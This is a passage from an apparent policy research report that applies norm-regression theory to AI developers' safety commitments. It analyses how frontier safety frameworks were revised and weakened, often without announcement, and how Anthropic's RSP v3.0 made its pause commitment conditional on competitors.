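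Schmidt and Sikkink think the rise more likely happened because helping the CIA gave governments a "green light" to commit abuses of their own than because the CIA's partners came under closer scrutiny. A European inquiry drew attention to European governments in 2007, but nearly all of the jump in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe. The Gambia had let American officials take two men out of the country in 2002. After an alleged coup attempt four years later, it arrested at least twenty-eight people and tortured some of them. When an American official complained, the speaker of the Gambian parliament compared the policy to Guantanamo. This evidence is not proof, since governments that agreed to help the CIA may have been more willing to use harsh methods anyway.

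Implementation continued to advance. The number of states with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a man in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland and other governments that had helped the CIA.

Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that the American challenge strengthened the norm in some states and weakened it in others. They attribute much of the difference to whether officials expected punishment. In 2004, for example, an Irish official warned that a flight carrying prisoners through Shannon airport could put Ireland itself in breach of the torture conventions. Human rights practices did not worsen in democracies, even among the forty active partners.

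Lesch and colleagues find that the American challenge did not spread to the wider human rights regime, which they attribute more to the lack of hierarchy in the treaty bodies than to formal institutionalisation. That finding is compatible with the rise in torture among the CIA's partners, because governments can copy a practice without adopting the argument for it. If Schmidt and Sikkink are right, penalties should help protect developers' commitments, but Lesch and colleagues' account suggests that penalties could also provoke resistance if companies think the rules favour their rivals.

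### Measuring developers' commitments

No published study appears to have adapted the four indicators to AI developers. Doing so takes some judgement, because companies don't ratify treaties and their safety decisions are often confidential.

The evidence for concordance would be which companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which of the four duties their frameworks contain, and how their executives talk about those duties. A framework with an escape clause resembles a treaty ratified with a reservation, and a company that publishes thresholds but refuses outside evaluation resembles a state that joins the torture convention without recognising its committee. A count of published frameworks would not show either the escape clause or the refusal.

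Third-party reactions could come from rivals, governments, customers, investors, employees and independent evaluators. A reaction with practical consequences for the violator, such as the Dutch delay in sending troops to Afghanistan, is better evidence of the norm's robustness than a critical post on social media. A rival that complains about a breach may want a commercial advantage, but it is still appealing to the norm. If a rival instead responds by weakening its own framework, that is evidence that the norm is losing force.

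Compliance is fairly easy to assess for the duty to publish and hardest for the duty to stop. Suppose a company releases ten models and never pauses. If its safeguards were adequate each time, it complied fully, because the duty to stop never applied. If they were inadequate for three of the models, it broke the duty three times. The release record is the same in both cases, so outsiders also need the test results and the state of the safeguards to judge compliance. Better disclosure may reveal more breaches and make compliance seem to fall when only the reporting has changed.

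Implementation inside a company would include staff with the authority to block a release, secure systems ready before a threshold is reached, and money set aside to survive a pause. Outside the company, it would include laws, audits and penalties. Schmidt and Sikkink's results suggest giving particular weight to whether executives expect consequences for a breach, since a board committee that has never refused a release may have no effect in practice.

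### Whether norms die

Panke and Petersohn argued in *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) that some norms disappear, such as the bans on mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they used six case studies to work out when a challenge abolishes a norm and when it only limits it.

In Panke and Petersohn's account, a challenge to a norm is more likely to succeed if the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. If they are, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm is hard to reinterpret, so it dies if its surroundings change. A vague norm in stable surroundings survives, but the challengers reinterpret it to cover fewer cases. Panke and Petersohn also found that states often challenge a norm through negotiation if it belongs to an international organisation or regime, and by not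 complying if it does not.

This account suggests that developers' commitments would erode in different ways depending on how precisely they are worded. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified which test results would trigger a pause, and the technology was changing fast, so a powerful challenger would be more likely to delete such a clause than to reinterpret it. The Seoul commitments were worded more loosely and could stay in place while coming to require less. The comparison is imperfect because a company that rewrites its own policy is both the challenger and the author, and no outsider can outvote it.

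Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms such as those on torture, mercenaries and submarine warfare become obsolete, change, or give way to other norms, but rarely cease to exist in any form. They reject the claims that the torture ban is dying and that the other two norms are dead. They criticise earlier scholars for treating norms as isolated units and for judging them by compliance, which rises and falls. A norm embedded in a wider structure of rules can recover even from widespread violations.

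Part of this disagreement is about words. McKeown calls a new exception to the torture ban regress, but Percy and Sandholtz could call it modification. Showing that a norm still exists does not show that it requires as much as before. Percy and Sandholtz's argument from wider structures is also weaker for AI developers, because the torture ban belongs to a dense body of human rights law backed by courts, whereas the duty to stop began in company policies and a voluntary declaration.

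García Iommi calls a norm internalised when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation, terms she takes from Wiener. Roughly, this means that the norm is in force as a formal rule, the group it governs recognises it as appropriate, and the people concerned can accept it in light of their own background. A norm can meet these conditions without full compliance. People can also go on disputing how it applies, and those disputes help to keep it internalised. Finnemore and Sikkink had described internalisation as a stage of almost automatic compliance, which makes it hard to say that states ever internalised the torture ban.

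On this definition, developers' testing record does not by itself show whether they have internalised the duty to test. They might miss a safety test despite having internalised the duty, or comply for a long time only because testing is cheap.

### Violation, replacement and latency

Norm regression is a change in what people expect, so distinguishing it from a single act of violation requires at least two observations. If a company releases a model without the promised tests, and governments and rivals protest, it has violated a norm that still has defenders. If another company does the same two years later and nobody thinks it needs explaining, the norm has regressed. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that violations can even develop a norm, because they give international institutions occasion to deal with it.

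Replacement is harder to separate from regression. García Iommi treats it as one of three causes of regression, along with obsolescence and change, while Percy and Sandholtz see it as part of the reason norms rarely die. For developers, it is more useful to treat replacement separately, because a company may drop one duty in favour of another that offers similar protection. For instance, it might replace its own promise to pause with an agreement that a regulator must approve each release. A promise to publish a report after each release may be worthwhile, but it would not offer similar protection. A norm can also weaken without being replaced.

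A latent norm has lost its influence for now but can regain it. *How Norms Die (2014)*, an essay on torture and assassination in American policy, argues that well-insulated professionals are the best guardians of norms that restrain the use of force. In a democracy, public panic and appeals to the public interest can overwhelm them. But the essay warns against declaring a norm dead too early. In 2009, President Obama prohibited cruel treatment of detainees in one of his first official acts, which arguably revived the ban on torture. Schmidt and Sikkink point out that his administration held nobody accountable for the earlier abuses, so the revival was incomplete.

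A duty to stop can look latent because no model has yet been dangerous enough to trigger it, so people not mentioning it is not evidence of regression. If a dangerous model appears and people cite the duty as a reason to hold the model back, the duty was still available. If nobody cites it, the duty may have regressed or never become established.

### Four readings of a weakened commitment

Suppose a company replaces an unconditional promise to pause with a promise to publish regular risk assessments. The change can be interpreted in at least four ways.

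The company may have contributed to regression. On this reading, others expected developers to stop when their safeguards were inadequate, and the change helps make stopping optional. McKeown and García Iommi mainly have internalised norms in mind, but a norm can also lose support during its cascade. This reading holds only if the expectation was already widely shared, which has to be shown with evidence from before the change.

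Alternatively, the norm may never have reached the internalisation stage of its life cycle. If only a few companies ever accepted the duty to stop, and nobody expected them to honour it when that required major sacrifices, then the indicators would have been low from the beginning, and the duty's removal shows how little support it had.

If one norm were replacing the other, the duty to disclose risk would gain support as the duty to stop lost support. Companies would defend the change by saying that the new duty protects people better, and critics would begin to judge companies by it. The main test is whether the new duty can ever prevent a dangerous release, directly or by prompting someone else to intervene.

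If disputes over how to apply a norm served to clarify it, they would leave its core claim in place. Experience with an early policy might show, for example, that a test gave false alarms or that pausing training did little good when the danger lay in deployment. The company and its critics would then settle on a narrower rule that still forbade some releases. The dispute would also have to end eventually, given what Zimmermann and colleagues found about permanent disputes.

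The predictions in the table are inferences from these theories. Its last four rows assume that the weakening begins with the duty to stop.

| | Regression | Never internalised | Replacement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Falls from an earlier high | Low or shallow throughout | Moves from the old duty to the new one | Core claim keeps its support |
| Third-party reactions | Later breaches draw less criticism than similar earlier ones | Weak from the beginning | Critics start to enforce the new duty | Critics dispute the rule's meaning, then converge |
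| Compliance | Falls when the duty becomes costly | Patchy, with no clear decline | Falls for the old duty, rises for the new one | Steady or better under the clearer rule |
| Implementation | Companies dismantle or bypass safeguards and procedures | Companies never built much | Staff, money and legal force move to the new duty | Procedures become more specific |
| Publish a framework | Survives at first, with less binding content | May be well established by itself | Gains importance | Frameworks explain triggers more exactly |
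| Test and disclose | Tests become fewer, later or less open | Differs between companies | Gains most if disclosure is the substitute | Companies agree on which tests count |
| Match safeguards to thresholds | Thresholds rise or disappear | Few companies ever set firm ones | May give way to case-by-case assessment | Thresholds become clearer without permitting more danger |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Becomes optional after others had come to expect it | Few companies accept it, and it rarely affects a decision | Gives way to a duty meant to do the same job | Narrower or clearer, but still forbids some releases |

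The wording of one revised policy will rarely show which reading is correct. Regression and a stalled life cycle can produce the same weak commitment today, so they differ mainly in what people expected earlier. Regression and clarification can both begin with a narrower rule, and it may be impossible to tell them apart until there is a model that the narrower rule should stop.

The answer may also differ between duties. Publishing a framework could be on its way to internalisation while only a minority of developers commit to pausing. Both readings could also apply to the same company at different times. It might start by clarifying when it would pause and later, if nobody objected, stop treating the pause as an obligation.

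## How revised safety frameworks differ from earlier versions

Seven of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks have revised theirs at least once: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Readers can tell whether a revision strengthened, weakened or only clarified a commitment only by comparing it with the earlier version.

Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford made the fullest comparison of old and new versions in *Silent Revision* (2026). Zhu traced individual commitments from one version to the next and checked how much of the change each company had disclosed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and recorded how xAI's and Google DeepMind's scores changed when the companies published new versions.

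### What counts as a weakening

A revision weakens a commitment if it requires less of the developer. The new text might cover fewer models, set a higher threshold, involve fewer outsiders, require less disclosure, attach a milder consequence to a bad test result, or replace "will" with "may".

Rewording does not change an obligation. When Meta renamed "internal deployment" as "closed deployment" in a list of release types, the list still covered the same releases. Shortened lists are harder to judge. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the rule, so cutting an item is a material change, but treats a list that begins with "such as" as illustration. In December 2025, xAI (2025) said that it drew on standards such as those of two standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and gave the Forum's red-teaming protocols as an example. The next version,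 from June 2026, named only the two standards bodies (xAI, 2026). Zhu's rule would not count this deletion as material, though readers concerned about red-teaming might disagree.

A relocated commitment is one that has moved to another document. In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic planned security audits that it expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments and testing by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 omits this passage. The nearest equivalent is a general statement in a separate compliance document that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu groups relocations with weakenings, which is debatable because a promise could gain legal force by moving, although in this case the new wording is vaguer. Only eight commitments moved this way, so the grouping hardly affects Zhu's totals.

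A company may also revise its framework because it has learned something. Stelling and colleagues point out that some revisions may reflect a company's discovery that its first commitment was badly calibrated, and that a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text. But a company that drops a test because it gave false alarms has still promised less. Whether the change was good depends on the evidence, which outsiders can weigh only if the company identifies and explains the change. Stelling and colleagues add that this uncertainty matters more when a change comes shortly before an important release.

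### How Zhu traced the commitments

Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve frameworks that METR counted, and anything each company had published about its revisions. The corpus has 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Companies replaced nine of the 43 files without changing the version number. Most of these replacements corrected typos or links, but in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text, also labeled version 1.1, that no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it.

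The seven companies that revised their frameworks produced nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Anthropic had published redlines (copies with every edit marked) for five pairs, so Zhu treated those changes as fully disclosed. Zhu traced twelve of the other fourteen.

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so both "we must" and "we may" count. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that governed the same thing and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Commitments found only in the newer version counted as additions. This gave 710 entries.

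A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act or take part
- the strength of the obligation
- what the company will disclose, and to whom
- the consequence of a given result

Zhu ranked verbs on a four-step scale to judge the strength of an obligation. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice ranked highest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. This rule applied to 54 changes and somewhat inflates the number of weakenings.

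### The silent revision rate

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu counted changelogs and announcement posts as company accounts, but not remarks by individual employees.

One change in Meta's April 2026 revision passes this test. The old framework barred Meta from releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but the new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The changelog records the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu codes this change as announced.

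Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers can tell from this that the interval changed but not that it doubled, so Microsoft only partially announced the change.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it replaced a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change. Zhu calls such changes "silent", a term that describes the public record and implies nothing about motive.

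The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

A vague mention counts as no mention in the strict rate and as a sufficient mention in the lenient rate. The difference between the two rates, P / M, is the share of changes that the company mentioned only in general terms.

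Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 involved 86 material changes, the most of any revision in the study. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not identify 27. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and unidentified changes, is 67%, and the lenient rate, which counts only unidentified changes, is 31%.

Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its unconditional pause commitment, so Zhu counts that change as announced. It was less clear about testing. Version 2.2 called for a full assessment whenever a model showed a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports but did not say that it had removed the fourfold trigger. It also did not mention dropping its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

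Stelling and colleagues cite this revision as proof that a company can change its framework openly, because Anthropic published so much of its reasoning. Zhu's count is consistent with their view on the pause commitment. But although Anthropic's explanation ran to more than 14,000 words, readers could not have identified two thirds of the changes from it.

### The direction of change

Of the 306 existing commitments that companies materially changed, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Excluding the 54 mixed cases, the share is 70%. The result does not depend on any single company, since leaving out each one in turn gives shares between 67% and 78%.

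The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these are counted as material changes, as they are in Zhu's silent revision rate, the share of weakenings falls to 48%, or 230 of about 480. (The rows of Zhu's table add up to 480, but the figures in the text add up to 479.) The 75% figure describes what happens to existing commitments when a company edits them, while the 48% figure describes the revisions as a whole.

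| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
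| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision. Without Meta, weakenings would make up 55% of all material changes. The figures measure how often companies loosened their promises, but not how much protection was lost, because every change counts equally. An addition doesn't necessarily offset a loss, since a new sentence about what a company "may" do counts as much as a new duty to stop. Microsoft's longer interval between discussions likewise counts as much as the end of Anthropic's unconditional pause commitment.

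The older versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments, a total that counts a commitment again each time it came up for revision. Companies left about 43% of these materially unchanged. They weakened, removed or moved another 43% and strengthened the rest.

Anthropic loosened its general commitment to pause sixteen months before version 3.0 of its RSP. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it replaced its original promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog. Under the new version, Anthropic's leaders could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker or simpler to implement. Such measures might well make a pause unnecessary, and version 2.2 still promised to pause training in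 some circumstances.

### What companies told their readers

In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies did not announce 252 of 392 material changes (64%) on the strict reading, or 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The strict rate falls to 49% if Zhu counts by section of the document instead of by commitment, and treats a section as announced when the company announced anything in it.

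These rates leave out xAI, the company that disclosed least, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu gives no rate to such revisions because there is no account to compare with the text. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the industry's strict rate to 71% and its lenient rate to 43%.

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of their weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of their strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu finds the same tendency in seven of the eight revisions. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical test for the overall comparison (p = 0.022) assumes that each change is independent, but the changes are clustered in eight documents. Zhu does not rely on that kind of test elsewhere for this reason. Some comparisons within single revisions also include only two or four strengthenings.

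If partial announcements count as announcements, the difference almost disappears, with companies leaving 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced. But they described weakenings more vaguely, partially announcing 37% of them compared with 22% of strengthenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for incomplete changelogs. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, the people who write the changelog know which changes they meant to make and may never notice the rest. This accounts for the gaps but not for why weakenings are covered worse than other changes. The second is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure but conducts its business differently, and so talks more about what it has added than about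 what it has loosened. Zhu thinks decoupling better explains why changelogs report weakenings less fully, but notes that authors may simply be enthusiastic about their new ideas. The data do not settle the matter, because the difference between weakenings and other changes lies almost entirely in vague descriptions.

The form of the account does not seem to matter much. Companies left 70% of changes unidentified in narratives and 61% in itemised lists, a gap that could easily be chance. Length was also a poor guide, as Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate in the study.

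### How reliable the coding is

Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by Anthropic, first coded the entries using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then individually checked 244 of the 710 entries and a sample of 45 from the rest. One of those 45 needed correcting. Zhu also had the model repeat the work three times and re-examined the 249 entries on which any of the runs disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries.

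Zhu was the only human coder, and all the independent coding was done by models built by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Their coding shows no obvious bias towards Anthropic, which accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings. The overall share of weakenings is also lower with Anthropic left out than with any other company left out. This is weak reassurance, because Anthropic also has the longest record of revisions. The models share a developer and followed the same rulebook, so they could also make the same mistakes.

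The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On that last question, the two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The disagreements were mainly over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

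Zhu's earlier round of coding gave a strict rate of 67% and a lenient rate of 53%. After the re-examination moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced, the strict rate fell to 64% and the lenient rate to 30%. Both rounds found that weakenings predominate and that, on a strict reading, companies leave most changes unidentified. The lenient rate deserves less confidence. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so it is unknown whether 64% is unusually high.

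### How "would" became "may" at xAI

Stelling and colleagues used a different method and similarly concluded that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, giving xAI and Google DeepMind as examples. They scored each framework against practices drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

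In its February draft, xAI (2025) said that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe involving its systems, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement and cut off the accounts involved. It would also temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the risk, and would hold a post-mortem afterwards. In the August version, xAI (2025) said that it "may" take each of these steps, and that it would consider contacting the authorities only if it decided this was warranted.

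The change matters because a company that says only that it may act breaks no promise if it doesn't. If xAI had kept a dangerous system running in March 2025, a critic could have quoted the February draft against it. After August, the critic could have quoted only a statement that xAI might shut the system down. Even so, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, the joint highest score among the twelve frameworks. The other frameworks also left developers a good deal of discretion.

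In the February draft, xAI also promised to have internal and qualified external teams attack the safeguards on its model, Grok. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to external testing of safeguards in the August version. xAI had said in February that it would publish any material change to its benchmarks or thresholds within a reasonable period. In August it said only that it might revise the benchmarks.

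However, the draft was weaker than its wording suggests. It applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI introduced the list of emergency steps with the word "potentially". Its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology. The August version covered xAI's existing models and set two actual limits. A model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Zhu's count of 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions describes the revision better than Stelling and colleagues' table, which lists only the losses.

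The improvement did not last. By June 2026 xAI had replaced the numerical limit on dishonesty with a general judgement about whether each risk was acceptable. That revision made 24 changes that weakened the framework and 10 that strengthened it, and xAI again gave no account of what had changed. It did say that it would review the framework periodically, and it told readers to "expect significant changes" as its models improved.

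Google DeepMind similarly weakened its verbs when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 of its safety framework in September 2025. In version 2.0, the company said it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and new work on threats. In version 3.0, it said it may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary. Version 3.0 also dropped the list of what that monitoring should draw on, which had included attempts at misuse and continued testing. It removed detail from some capability thresholds as well, including a numerical benchmark for AI research.

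Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review decisions under it: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The company may have reorganised its committees, or wanted to avoid rewriting the framework whenever it did. But the change makes it much harder for a journalist or regulator to ask whether the responsible body met before a particular release and what it decided, because the framework no longer names that body.

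### Change without an argument

A company that edits its framework without comment gives no reason that anyone could classify as applicatory or validity contestation. Stimmer's covert exceptionalism does not fit well either. A developer that publishes weaker wording and then follows it has not violated its current framework, and anyone who kept the old copy can see the difference.

No published study appears to explain where silent revision fits in norm theory. Silent revision is probably best described as change without contestation, in which the written standard changes but nobody has to defend the change. Contestation can follow if someone notices the edit and the company has to explain it.

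OpenAI listed only some of the changes from its April 2025 revision in the changelog. It did list that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split AI safety and security experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. Readers of the changelog could debate the competitor clause, but they would not have learned there that the revision also weakened the commitment on external and government access.

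Silent revision also makes the usual indicators of a norm's robustness misleading. The number of published frameworks stays the same, so concordance appears to hold. Few people react to a change they have not noticed, so their silence does not mean they accept it. Compliance may even seem to improve if a company has dropped the promises it was most likely to break. Zhu points out that an auditor who works from the current text takes every unnoticed weakening as the new baseline.

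For the same reason, the 75% figure is not by itself evidence of norm regression. It shows that companies loosened many of their written promises, which could equally happen if outsiders had never expected much of them. If companies describe the changes that weaken their promises more vaguely than those that strengthen them, that would suggest that they expect disapproval and that the norm retains some force. The evidence for that difference is still too fragile to support a firm conclusion.

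xAI's unexplained revisions do conflict with the Seoul commitments, which it signed and which require companies to give reasons for a change. It has arguably failed the condition on which it was free to revise, whatever one thinks of the changes themselves.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say which way the commitment moved, in a form that readers can check against the text. California already requires developers to justify material modifications, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog that states how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy either with a general remark that its safeguards are now less prescriptive. The three revisions in the study from before California's law took effect in January 2026 had a strict rate of 60%, and the five from afterwards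 had a rate of 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it made developers' accounts of their changes more complete.

A redline would be the easiest way to comply. Zhu examined one that Anthropic published for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while the two prose summaries published with it missed two of them on the strict reading. But the redline also marked corrections to dates and single words, and for two of the five changes, Anthropic did not state in any published material whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A useful list would need to show the marked text and state whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment.

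The proposal has weaknesses. The developer would usually be the first to decide which changes are material. Having to disclose every weakening also gives a company a reason to write vague commitments, since it can interpret a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" more loosely without editing it. And disclosure does not stop a company from lowering its standards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the laws lack minimum standards, independent verification and any barrier to weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. Requiring developers to list material changes would provide none of these, although it would show critics and regulators which changes to challenge.

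Readers would also need the old texts to verify what changed. Anthropic's separate compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, from December 2025 to July 2026. When Zhu collected the files, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

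## Pause commitments made conditional on competitors

Anthropic did announce its most consequential change of 2026. Many readers had taken the pause commitment in its RSP to be unconditional. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what rival developers do.

### How earlier versions dealt with rivals

In 2023 Anthropic called its promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. In a footnote, it explained that it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. Otherwise a company could point to a rival's dangerous model and claim that its own added little danger. Anthropic rejected that reasoning to avoid a "race to the bottom".

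The only exception to the pause commitment was the clause for extreme emergencies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened this clause in the second version of the policy. The wider clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

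From then on, as Williams and Freund point out, every commitment in the policy was conditional in principle. But the condition was in a footnote, while version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help an expert team make new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal them. Meeting this standard would probably require security at about Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's security scale. At this threshold, Anthropic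 itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to more kinds of use, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers.

An appendix describes when competitors' conduct would require Anthropic to do more. The appendix's two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

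| State of the competition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
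| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one comparable rival is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the cases left over from the other three, and Anthropic did not write it. It describes the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

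The new rules also treat uncertainty differently. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic cannot find out how safe or how advanced its rivals are, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

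When a developer promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, the delay shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, it can delay for about six months before the promise lapses, whether or not it has solved the safety problem.

A model could be very dangerous without being "highly capable" in Anthropic's sense. Neither promise to delay would cover a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not greatly speed up research. Anthropic would still have to provide the protections it promised unconditionally, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not.

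The overall change has been described as a new baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it might lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### What Anthropic added

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two kinds of document Anthropic introduced in version 3.0, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it failed to reach it. By April 2026 Anthropic had reported reaching two goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how its data retention policies affected its safeguards.

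Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company wants to go ahead partly because its rivals already pose similar risks, a line of reasoning known as marginal risk analysis, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

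Anthropic must get external review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted the public version so heavily that an outside researcher could not assess its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise a decision but not block it, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally have the final say.

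Williams and Freund welcome the reports because they cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. They say no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

These additions strengthen the duty to test and disclose, but they are a weak substitute for the duty to stop. If the company reports high risk, the board, the Trust or a government might intervene, but the policy does not require any of them to do so.

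### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. None of these revisions restored the old commitment to pause.

| Version | Firmer or clearer | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not cover | None significant, according to Anthropic |
| 3.2, 29 April | The Trust can request an external review and must approve the reviewers | None listed |
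| 3.3, 26 May | The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far worse harm | The model must be able to replace a scarce specialist, not just give significant help |
| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see the unredacted reports |

The change in version 3.1 is easy to overrate. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its promises about competitors did not apply, but by its own account it had always been free to do so. (Anthropic and OpenAI both used that freedom later in 2026.)

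Anthropic gave the Trust more substantial powers in version 3.2. Under version 3.0, the company chose its reviewers after consulting the Trust and could put off a review until a report met the conditions for compulsory review. The Trust can now ask for a review of any Risk Report, though the review may be private.

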